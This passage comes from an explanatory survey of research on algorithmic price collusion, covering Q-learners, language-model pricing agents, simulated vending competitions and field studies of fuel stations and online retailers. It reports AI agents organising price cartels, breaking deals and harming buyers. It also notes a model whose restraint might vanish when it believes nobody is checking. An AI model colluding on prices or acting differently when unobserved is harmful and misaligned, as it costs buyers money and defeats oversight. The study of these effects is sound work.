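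Results conflict for another modern method, proximal policy optimisation, which is also common in training language models. Frick reports that it exceeded 80% on the profit index after about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever the rival did. Bichler and colleagues found that it moved towards the competitive price, whether products were identical or different. The length of the runs may explain part of the conflict, since a learning rival should eventually discover that it can easily undercut a seller that always charges a high price.

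Slow learning does not necessarily protect buyers, because algorithms can also be slow to reach competitive prices. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, pairs of sellers that did not use their rival's prices took a median of 600,000 periods to reach competitive prices. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) examines simple algorithms that keep adjusting the price in whichever direction currently raises profit. Prices can stay high during a long transition even if these algorithms end up competing. Each firm chooses how fast its algorithm learns, and speeding it up also changes how the rival's algorithm behaves. A firm may therefore do best by choosing slow learning, while its customers keep paying the higher price.

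## Are the high prices held up by threats?

When researchers forced one Q-learner to cut its price in the original pricing experiment, its rival cut too, and prices later climbed back. A cartel that punishes cheating would behave this way. But prices can also stay high without threats if the sellers never discover that undercutting would be profitable.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that the remedy depends on what keeps prices high. If it is a threat, a firm gains nothing by installing an agent that undercuts, so a remedy has to weaken the threat, for example by making price cuts harder for rivals to detect. If it is a learning error, a firm has a reason to install an agent that experiments more or estimates demand correctly, because that agent will earn more by undercutting.

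### What a threat has to do

In game theory, a reward-punishment scheme sets out how players should act and punishes deviations enough to make them unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trace the idea to the economist James Friedman's trigger strategy. In the earlier pricing example, this strategy meant keeping the price high until someone undercut it, then competing forever.

The comparison made there works for any profits. Let π_C be a seller's profit per period while both sellers charge the high price, π_D its profit in a period when it alone undercuts, π_N its profit at the competitive price, and δ the discount factor. A seller that keeps to the high price earns π_C/(1 − δ) in total, and one that undercuts earns π_D once and π_N in every later period. The threat therefore deters undercutting if

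π_C/(1 − δ) ≥ π_D + δ · π_N/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C)/(π_D − π_N).

In the standard pricing market, each seller earns 0.337 at the monopoly price and 0.223 at the competitive price. If one seller undercuts the monopoly price, its best price is about 1.66, which earns it 0.412. The threshold discount factor is therefore (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.4. The Q-learners' discount factor of 0.95 is far above this, so a threat could sustain even the monopoly price.

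The threat must also be credible, meaning that the sellers would carry it out. Friedman's threat is credible because each seller does best by charging the competitive price if it expects the other to do the same.

Punishment need not last forever to deter undercutting. With δ = 0.95, a single period at the competitive price costs the undercutter 0.95 × (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.108, more than the 0.075 it gained. Dilip Abreu devised schemes in which a seller that fails to carry out its part of a punishment sets off a new one. Edward Green and Robert Porter studied sellers that choose how much to produce and can see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean that someone has cheated by producing too much, or only that demand is weak, so a price war can break out even when nobody has cheated. The Q-learners' brief price war and return to high prices could therefore be part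 of a genuine punishment scheme, even though Friedman's punishment is permanent.

### High prices without a threat

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found high prices among Q-learners that could not have been using threats. Some had no memory of past prices, so they couldn't react to an undercut. Others gave no weight to future profits, so the prospect of a reaction couldn't deter them from undercutting. They sold identical products and should have competed the price down almost to cost, but their prices settled well above it.

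Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, trace this result to the learners' starting estimates, which were all much too high. When a learner tries a price, it lowers its estimate for that price alone and moves on to another with a higher estimate. It stops searching once no other price has a higher estimate than its current one. If it tried 1.5 while its rival was charging 1.4 and sold nothing, it may never try 1.5 again, even if the rival has since moved up to 1.8 and a price of 1.5 would win every buyer.

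Asker and his co-authors found that prices fell when the learners updated their estimates for every price after each period, including those they hadn't charged. But calculating what the other prices would have earned requires some information about demand.

Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza studied spontaneous coupling between Q-learners without memory in a prisoner's dilemma. In spontaneous coupling, two learners' estimates rise and fall together. With the payoffs of the job-queue game, learners that both defect earn 1 each, and their estimates for defection soon fall below those for cooperation. Both then switch to cooperation and earn 2 each. If they tend to switch at about the same time, they rarely observe that defecting alone earns 3. They can then alternate between cooperation and defection indefinitely, although more random exploration would teach them to defect.

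Firms that estimate demand from their own prices and sales can make a similar mistake. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each one's sales are 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. The competitive price is 2/3 and the monopoly price is 1. If the two prices have always moved together, a seller that looks only at its own records will find that its sales equal 1 minus half its price, and will calculate that its most profitable price is 1, the monopoly price. It could earn 0.5625 instead of 0.5 by cutting its price to 0.75 while its rival stayed at 1, and only its faulty estimate keeps it from doing so.

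*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* shows that prices can start to move together even if the sellers first experiment independently. If they begin with similar prices on the same side of the competitive level, they first adjust in the same direction. The prices in their records are then correlated, which biases their estimates and keeps their prices moving together. In simulations of this example where both sellers started at around 0.66, just below the competitive price, about three quarters of runs ended close to the monopoly price.

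Wu and Zeevi found that this kind of outcome is fragile when sellers keep experimenting. In their simulations, most runs ended above the competitive price if both sellers reduced their experimentation at the same rate. If one seller experimented much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level. The seller that varies its price more gets a nearly correct estimate of demand, because its rival's price doesn't follow most of its changes. The other seller's estimates stay biased and it keeps losing revenue, so it has a reason to experiment more too. But the constant experimentation that makes prices competitive also reduces each seller's revenue, because each keeps charging prices slightly different from the one it estimates is best.

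### The case for genuine collusion

Calvano and colleagues accept that learning errors can keep prices high, but they argue that these errors don't explain the original experiment. They call high prices "genuine" collusion if punishment sustains them and "spurious" if the sellers are missing a chance to earn more. To tell the two apart, they simulated a market like the one Asker and his co-authors used, in which the product costs sellers 1 and buyers pay up to 2. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each setting.

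Learners without memory settled on prices well above cost if their starting estimates were too high. Learners that started with neutral estimates and explored at random, as in the original experiment, almost always settled on a price of about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

When the learners could remember the last period's prices, those with inflated starting estimates charged high prices even if they cared almost nothing about the future. The random explorers competed when they were impatient and earned more than 80% of monopoly profits when they were patient enough. Their behavior supports the threat explanation, since a threat works only on a seller that cares about later profits. The patient random explorers also punished a forced price cut, while the learners whose high prices had to be spurious did not.

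The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of patience, because the discount factor also affects how quickly a Q-learner's estimates respond to new information.

Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin found a further difficulty. The original experiment's learners also start a price war after a rival *raises* its price. Calvano and colleagues reply that a trigger strategy can punish price rises too, so the collusion may still be genuine, but they find it puzzling that sellers would learn to do this by trial and error.

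### Tests on sellers that have stopped learning

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched off learning in their 1,024 replicated pairs and examined the finished strategies for a punishment scheme. With learning off, each seller's strategy is a fixed table that gives the seller's next price for each of the 225 possible pairs of last-period prices. The two tables determine all future prices from any starting point.

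In 914 pairs, every starting point led to the same constant prices or the same repeating cycle. These prices would have returned to normal after any disturbance, so their return after an undercut is not evidence of a threat. Pairs of randomly filled tables also returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, though they took 14 periods on average, compared with 5 for the trained pairs. When the researchers forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, to an average of about 1.51.

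The original researchers pointed out that a small forced cut often led both sellers to cut further, which would be odd if prices were merely drifting back to their resting point. But these tables make prices jump from one pair to another instead of drifting, so a deeper cut on the way back doesn't require a threat either.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next paired sellers that had trained with different partners. With learning still off, the average price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, or a price of about 1.53. It fell just as far when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price. The researchers conclude that high prices are a convention specific to each pair, which neither seller can transfer to a new partner.

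They also matched each seller with a scripted rival that would keep its price high until undercut and then punish forever. Of the 2,048 sellers, 77% undercut this rival within four periods and never returned to cooperation. The researchers could write working punishment rules by hand in tables of the same size, so the table format didn't cause the failure.

These two tests show that the sellers had not learned a general rule for dealing with rivals. They are weaker evidence about how two sellers trained together behave toward each other. Whether a threat deters undercutting depends on both sellers' strategies, so two sellers could have learned a threat that works only between them.

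A more direct test is whether undercutting is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a seller to undercut for one period, then let it return to its learned table. The seller gained 0.035 on average in that period but lost 0.208, after discounting, in the price war that followed. Undercutting was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, similar to the original experiment.

The researchers then calculated the best plan of any length against the rival's fixed table. This plan raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one seller could have gained by changing its strategy. Longer training reduced the gain, but it was still 10.4% in five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment.

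A longer plan can succeed where a single undercut fails because the seller doesn't have to return to its old table, which would make it join the price war. The rival's table also follows no clear logic outside its usual prices, so a seller that knew the table could look for a sequence of prices that draws only a mild response or quickly brings the rival's price back up.

This seems to conflict with the original finding that both sellers were playing best responses in about half the runs. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read it, the original check tested for gains from changing one price at a time, starting from the prices the sellers reached. A pair can pass that check even if one seller could profit from a longer plan.

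Almost none of these high prices strictly count as an equilibrium harm under the equilibrium test, because some seller could have done better for its firm. However, a seller would need complete knowledge of its rival's table to find the best plan, and a real seller wouldn't have that.

### Forced price cuts in cloned markets

Tran and Yu applied the same test to several kinds of agent. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to deviate for a single period, and compared what its rival did next in the two versions. Both versions used the same random draws, so apart from some noise in the models' answers, any difference came from the forced deviation.

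Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and the researchers force one of them down to 1.63 in a copy of the run. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, and its response is 1. A seller that only maximises its current profit also lowers its price after a rival's cut, with a response between 0.29 and 0.44. Tran and Yu therefore count a rival as punishing only if its response is significantly larger than this and the cut is unprofitable for the seller that made it.

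The table shows the researchers' main results for the pricing game. The trained language model is Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, which they paired with a copy of itself after training. Its figures come from the first of several training runs.

| Agent | Profit index | Rival's response | Did undercutting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
| Language model trained against itself | 0.10 | 0.00 | No clear effect |
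| Language model trained against a rival that copies its last price | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Language model trained against a rival that often undercuts | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |
| GPT-5.2, prompted but not trained | 0.27 | 1.01 | No clear effect |

The Q-learners punished price cuts, as in the original experiment. In a simulated financial market, Q-learners reached an outcome close to a cartel's without any punishment. Traders in that market can earn more together by placing smaller orders. Random noise sometimes made large orders look unprofitable, and the learners gave up on them too early. When a trader placed a larger order, the others did not react, and it made more money. The same learning method can therefore produce cartel-like outcomes through punishment in one market and through a learning error in another.

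The two language models with a profit index of 0.96 charged almost identical prices, so an observer of the market could not have told them apart. The model trained against a copying rival had learned not to undercut, because that rival would match any price cut. But it had not learned to respond to being undercut, so a 10% price cut was profitable when it competed against a copy of itself. The model trained against an undercutting rival had learned to match price cuts, so a 10% cut lost money when two copies of it competed.

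Even this enforcement was weak. It appeared in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them. It was also a by-product of the model learning to match cuts to win back sales. A costly price war would have stopped the rival from undercutting for ten periods and earned more than matching, but no language model learned to start one unaided. In each of the nine runs, the model tried a price war at most 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cut. When the researchers forced a price war in one response out of ten, the model learned the tactic in all four runs, though mostly for the situations where they had forced it. Too little exploration can therefore keep an agent from discovering a useful threat, just as it can keep one from discovering that undercutting is profitable.

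Of the nine language-model pricing agents that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 punished its rivals, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Several other models charged high prices for reasons unrelated to their rivals. When Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten, which left the sellers' incentives unchanged, the price index changed in six of seven cases.

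The models' written reasoning was a poor guide to their behaviour. Open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses, but none of these models retaliated.

### A single undercut and a longer plan

Tran and Yu conclude that Q-learners punish in the pricing game, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that there is no punishment mechanism. But when each team forced a Q-learner to undercut for one period, both found that this usually lost money. Only Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best longer plan, which was profitable. Tran and Yu acknowledge that they tested only one-period deviations.

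The two teams also define enforcement differently. Tran and Yu count any sufficiently strong response, whatever rule produces it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso follow the theory of repeated games more closely and require a threat to make *every* deviation unprofitable. The Q-learners' responses meet only the looser definition.

In practice, even an incomplete threat could keep prices high. A firm that briefly tries a lower price would probably find that it earned less and go back to the high price. A firm with a good model of its rival's behaviour might find a better plan, but a real rival could adapt to that plan. Neither study tested this, because both examined Q-learners that had stopped learning.

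The evidence on re-matching suggests that separating sellers that have learned together is another way to bring prices down. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso mention doing this through new entrants, rotation of partners and retraining. Buyers may benefit only briefly if the sellers keep learning, since re-matched sellers in the original experiment soon learned to keep prices high again.

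## Do language-model agents also keep prices high?

The Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on high prices, and lost most of the gain when they faced a new rival. A language model is already trained on a vast amount of text, so a firm can have it set prices by writing a few sentences of instructions. In experiments, such agents often charge more than the competitive price within a few hundred periods. The gap depends heavily on the model, the wording of its instructions and the other sellers.

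### Two prompts, two price levels

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the standard pricing market. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it was the only seller. Claude 2.1 ended two of its three trial runs by refusing to set prices.

In each period, an agent receives its cost per unit, a price ceiling, and the last 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. The model has no memory between periods, so it also receives the plans and insights it wrote in the previous period. It is not given the demand formula or told that its rival is also a program, and it can communicate only through its prices. It then explains its reasoning, updates its plans and insights, and sets a price.

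Both prompts instructed the agent to make the user's long-run profit its top priority and to explore many pricing strategies. The first added only an instruction not to undermine profitability. The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that pricing below the competitor usually means selling more. Neither prompt mentioned collusion or retaliation.

Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times for 300 periods and averaged prices over the last 50. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive price of 1.473. The average with the second prompt was 1.69. If both sellers charged that, buyers would lose about 28% of their surplus. The first prompt led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.925, and the sellers' total profit was close to a monopolist's.

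When Fish and colleagues asked whether a price below the competitor's typically sells more, agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20. The extra sentence in the second prompt changed how the agents used a fact they already had.

In 21 further runs, an agent with the first prompt competed against an agent with the second. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the second prompt charged less than its rival and earned more. The near-monopoly prices under the first prompt may therefore not last if firms compare results and copy the more successful prompt.

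Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones should make threats less effective. But when Fish and colleagues added this instruction to the second prompt, the average price over 12 runs was again 1.69.

The prompt's wording also mattered in auctions. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, so competition should have pushed their bids up to nearly its full value. Each bidder made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt included the statement that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when it included the statement that higher bids win more often.

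### Planting a plan to avoid a price war

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the agents' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of them were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of those 221 came from agents given the first prompt.

What a model writes may not drive its choices, so the researchers tested whether such sentences affect prices. They returned a finished run to one of its early periods, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and had it set that period's price again. They left the price history unchanged. They ran this test with three different sentences, for both agents in all 42 runs and for each of periods 2 to 13, which gave 3,024 trials.

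The new prices were 0.039 higher than the original ones on average. They rose by 0.058 for agents with the second prompt and by 0.020 for agents with the first, perhaps because agents with the first prompt already tended to avoid price wars. The content of the planted sentences mattered, not just the erasing of the insights, because prices *fell* by 0.038 when the planted sentences recommended undercutting.

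The effect is small compared with the gap of about 0.22 between the second prompt's average price and the competitive price. It also covers only a single decision early in the run. Avoiding price wars is one cause of the high prices, but the experiment does not rule out others.

It is less clear that the rival would have started a price war. Fish and colleagues measured how an agent's price followed its competitor's previous price. With the first prompt, a cut of 0.10 by one seller was followed by a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next period. With the second prompt, the response was about 0.002. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment. But in Tran and Yu's version of the market, a seller that maximised its current profit would respond to the same cut by lowering its price by 0.03 to 0.04, which is more than the agents did with either prompt. Tran and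 Yu also found that only one of the nine models they prompted punished its rivals. The GPT-4 agents may have been avoiding price wars that their rivals would not have started.

### Later models in the same market

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2, a model two years newer, in another 21 runs. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Average profit was a little less than halfway from the competitive to the monopoly level. The more capable model still overcharged, but it earned a smaller share of the possible extra profit than GPT-4 had.

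Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated both prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again led to clearly higher prices, with 76% of runs ending above the competitive price but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the second prompt, the average price fell below the competitive price. The prompt's wording therefore also affected prices with a different developer's model, but unlike in the earlier experiment, only the first prompt led to high prices.

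### More sellers and a private channel

All these markets had two sellers, but the pricing experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026 had three to eight agents. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on price floors by the third round. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches.

Without the channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny. Anthropic does not report how high those prices were, so this second result doesn't show that customers overpaid. Anthropic also does not name the model or give the number of runs.

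Anthropic suggests that competition can disappear because the agents all act alike. If that is right, sellers that use different agents should compete harder.

### When the sellers differ

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an openly available reasoning model. They ran each combination of sellers ten times, for up to 1,000 periods. Each seller's prompt included a discount factor, which was 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for one that cared only about the current period.

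Two patient sellers settled at an average price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive price, while two impatient ones charged almost exactly the competitive price. Prices were 10% above the competitive price when a patient seller faced an impatient one, and 7% above it when both were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices.

Keppo and colleagues had predicted the last result from the theory of threats. Suppose a seller that undercuts once is caught with probability ρ, after which both sellers compete forever. With the same profit symbols as before, undercutting doesn't pay if

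δ ≥ (π_D − π_C)/[π_D − π_C + ρ · (π_C − π_N)].

Sustaining the monopoly price in the standard market requires a discount factor of about 0.4 if the rival always notices a price cut and 0.87 if it notices one time in ten. But demand in the experiment had no random element, so a seller that kept its price fixed and saw its sales fall could have worked out that its rival had undercut it. The model probably failed to use information it had.

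The percentages Keppo and colleagues report fall from 22% with two patient sellers to 3% with five. Part of this drop arises because they compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The last column of the table instead compares each market's price with the competitive price for that number of sellers.

| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Published rise | Rise over own benchmark |
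|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

With three sellers, the average price equals the monopoly price for three. Five sellers competed more, but buyers still overpaid. Prices never settled with five sellers, and the 1.51 is an average of the lowest price charged in the final period of each run, so the 15% figure understates the rise.

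Prices came closest to the competitive level when one seller was a language model and the other a Q-learner. They were 2% above that level if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above it if it continued. These figures again use the lowest final price. The Q-learner had trained with another Q-learner and then had only 1,000 periods with its new rival, far fewer than such programs usually need. The two did not coordinate quickly, but they might with more time.

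### Mixed markets that stay expensive

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion about mixed markets. Lee put four sellers in each market and used low-cost models from four developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. All had the same instructions, a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' first prompt. Lee tested eleven combinations of models, each in 20 runs of 200 periods. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

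The table gives averages over the last 50 periods. It leaves out the three combinations of two GPT sellers with two others, in which prices settled in only 6 of 60 runs.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 |
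| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

A market can have a low profit index and still be bad for buyers. In the all-GPT market, prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that many customers bought nothing, which hurt both buyers and sellers.

Opening prices explain much of the pattern. Every Gemini seller started at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. They cut their prices during the first 30 periods or so and then almost stopped changing them, so markets that opened at high prices tended to keep them. In four of the all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have at the competitive price. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although any of them could have earned far more by cutting its price.

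In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini kept prices up, but DeepSeek gained more from it. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and the lower price brought the DeepSeek sellers about 22% more profit. Economists call it price leadership when one firm holds a high price and others profit by selling just below it. Among the three models that settled on stable prices, DeepSeek earned more than Claude when the two competed, and both earned more than Gemini.

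Once prices had settled, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time. The other three models did so between 18% and 31% of the time. Lee calculates that if all four sellers charge the monopoly price, one that cuts to 1.50 raises its profit for that period from 0.20 to 0.34. Because retaliation was this rare, some of these sellers could probably have earned their firms more by undercutting. If so, the high prices were a fault in the agents, not an equilibrium harm. The evidence is incomplete because many of the undercuts were tiny, and a large one might have drawn a stronger response.

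### Why the two studies disagree

Lee's sellers differed only in which language model they used, while Keppo and colleagues mostly studied sellers that differed in their goals, information or type of algorithm. When Keppo and colleagues varied only the model, by pairing the 32-billion-parameter version with a 14-billion-parameter one, prices still settled 21% above the competitive level, which agrees with Lee's result.

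Prices also depend on the mix of models in the market. In most of Lee's mixed markets, each seller had one rival that used the same model. When all four sellers used different models, the average price was only 6% above the competitive price. This kind of variety requires more than two suppliers of pricing software, and buyers can't count on it.

The choice of model may also explain why results differ for larger markets. Four copies of Keppo and colleagues' model charged 1.63 on average, while prices in Lee's markets with four copies of one model ranged from 1.51 to 2.62. If there is a limit on how many sellers can keep prices high, it probably differs between models.

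Neither study is large enough to show which mixtures are safe. Lee found no significant difference between mixed and single-model markets overall, and no particular mixture had a significant effect in the main test after correction for the number of comparisons. The evidence on which model earns more is stronger, since one model earned significantly more than the other in each of the six pairings.

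Keppo and colleagues also repeated part of their study with GPT-5-mini, in five runs per combination. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. At 2.31, each would earn 0.239 a period, barely more than the 0.223 it would earn by competing. The average price fell to 2.00 when the sellers differed in patience and to 2.09 when they differed in information. Both averages are closer to the monopoly price, so these differences probably raised the sellers' profits as well as helping buyers.

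### Prompts optimised for profit

Firms increasingly let software improve their agents' prompts. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had a second language model rewrite the sellers' strategic advice after each batch of simulated markets. This model saw both sellers' complete records and gave them the same advice. Tian forbade it to use the advice to pass secret information.

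The sellers already charged prices above the competitive level before the rewriting started. After three rounds, their prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to what it would earn under a monopoly. Their total profit had not risen significantly, so most of the improvement came from dividing the gains more evenly and reliably. The resulting advice included keeping a stable relative discount and avoiding ties, and it also worked in markets that were not used in the rewriting.

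This set-up resembles a software company that gives two competitors the same pricing advice and learns from both. Two firms that each tuned a prompt for their own profit might reach a different outcome. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different prompts, the agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting earned more, so an optimiser working for only one firm might well discover undercutting.

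### A cartel of vending machines

The company Andon Labs tests models in a much richer setting, a simulation in which each model runs a vending machine business for a year. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, the machines are all at the same location. Each model starts with $500 and tries to finish with as much money as possible.

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 competed there against Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Futurism and Inc. both report that Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel with its rivals. Fish and colleagues cite this case as a sign that price-fixing could be worse outside their experiment, in which agents could not talk to each other.

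Newer models have not behaved consistently. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 formed cartels less often, apparently because it expected the simulation to punish them. In one case it rejected a plan to raise prices together as risky and probably against the rules. This restraint could disappear if the model thought nobody was checking. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

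In a simulated vending competition published in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that the others agreed and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Breaking the agreement carried no penalty, so each seller still had the same reason to undercut the others. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 still finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

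These models are newer than GPT-5.2, the strongest model that Fish and colleagues tried in the standard market. The simulation shows that such models can propose, join or betray a cartel without being told to. It is a poor measure of how much buyers would lose, because a market with many products, suppliers and negotiations has no simple competitive price to compare with.

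## What has been seen in real markets, and what does competition law reach?

Researchers who simulate a market know which program each seller uses and what the competitive price would be, but in a real market they usually know neither. In field studies, researchers therefore look for indirect signs of pricing software, such as a fuel station that suddenly starts changing its prices more often, and then check what happened to prices. Competition law mostly punishes sellers for agreeing on prices, but software can raise prices without any agreement.

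### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013. According to trade publications, pricing software based on machine learning became widely available to stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used price records for every station from 2016 to 2018 to study how the software affected margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices.

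No public record shows which stations bought the software. Assad and colleagues therefore tested each station for abrupt changes in how often it changed its price, how large its price changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 30% of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017.

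Adopters might differ from other stations in ways that also affect margins, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, and its decision should depend little on conditions at any one station.

Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change in margins after adopting the software. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted it, but rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%, if both did. Prices there rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. If the software had only improved stations' forecasts of demand, stations without rivals should have gained too.

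Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit software that has to learn. But even at ten price changes a day, a year contains fewer than 4,000 periods, and the Q-learners in the simulated markets needed hundreds of thousands of periods. If the German software did learn to keep prices high, it learned much faster than the simulated Q-learners.

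When both stations had adopted, each was also more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The method partly builds in the faster response to cuts, because the researchers used faster reactions to rivals as one sign of adoption, but that doesn't explain the difference between cuts and rises. The stations may have answered cuts quickly as a threat to rivals, or just to keep customers.

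Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise the final version of the study, which they wrote with Assad and Xu. The final version uses four signs of adoption, including reactions to oil prices and local weather, and classifies about 20% of stations as adopters. Margins rise by about 15% on average, compared with 9% in the earlier draft, and by almost 40% in markets with two or three stations where all of them adopted. The main finding held when the method of identifying adopters changed, but the size of the average effect depends considerably on that method.

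The study can't show how the software sets prices or whether neighbouring stations bought it from the same company. Harrington (2024) writes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. Rivals that share a supplier may have higher margins because of that supplier, rather than because their programs separately learned not to compete. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand. They recommend that authorities find out which stations use which software.

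A Brazilian case shows that the problem remains even when the supplier is known. Economists at Brazil's competition authority studied petrol stations that use software from Aprix. According to Truth on the Market's *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (2026), they found a modest price increase and a risk of coordination, but did not establish a cartel. They warned that other factors could explain the higher average prices at these stations.

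### Online shops that react faster

Software can also raise prices just by letting one seller react faster than another. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) tracked the prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two could change prices within an hour, one did so daily and two weekly. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, they report that the faster retailers reacted to price changes by slower ones and charged substantially less.

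Buyers don't necessarily benefit from this, because the slower retailers also adapt. In the earlier example, two sellers have no costs, and each one's sales are 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. If they set prices simultaneously, each charges 2/3 and earns 0.444.

Now suppose one seller sets its price weekly and the other reacts within the hour. If the slow seller charges *p*, the fast seller's best reply is 1/2 + *p*/4. The slow seller's sales are then

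1 − *p* + ½ · (1/2 + *p*/4) = 1.25 − 0.875*p*.

Its profit, *p* times this amount, is largest at *p* = 0.714, and the fast seller replies with 0.679. Both prices are above 0.667. The slow seller earns 0.446 and the fast one 0.460, so both gain at the buyers' expense.

The slow seller charges more because it knows that its rival would respond to a price cut by lowering its own price. It has no reason to match its rival's speed if both would then set prices at the same moment again, since it would earn slightly less. Neither seller makes a threat or a mistake. This is an equilibrium harm in the strict sense, unlike most of the high prices that Q-learners reach.

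The retail data support only part of this account. They show which retailers react to which rivals and which charge less, but the fast retailers could also charge less because their costs are lower. The conclusion that *all* prices are higher than they would otherwise be comes from the model.

### Repricing tools on Amazon

Many sellers on Amazon offer the same product and use automatic repricing tools to compete for the sale. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that sellers who started using such a tool cut their prices by about 17%, and that market prices fell by about 10%, so automation helped buyers at first.

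Constant undercutting is bad for sellers, so repricing companies developed "resetting" strategies. A repricing tool using one undercuts the cheapest rival until the price reaches a minimum set by the seller, then raises the price sharply so that rivals might follow. When a seller adopted this strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. A rise of that size would cancel the original fall, although the two figures may not come from the same products.

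In Musolff's model, the average price over such a cycle is the monopoly price, and cycles could become much more common if the available tools stay the same. Such cycles were still rare in the data, so this larger effect is a prediction. The study also provides little evidence about programs that learn, because the tools it covers follow fixed rules that sellers choose from a menu.

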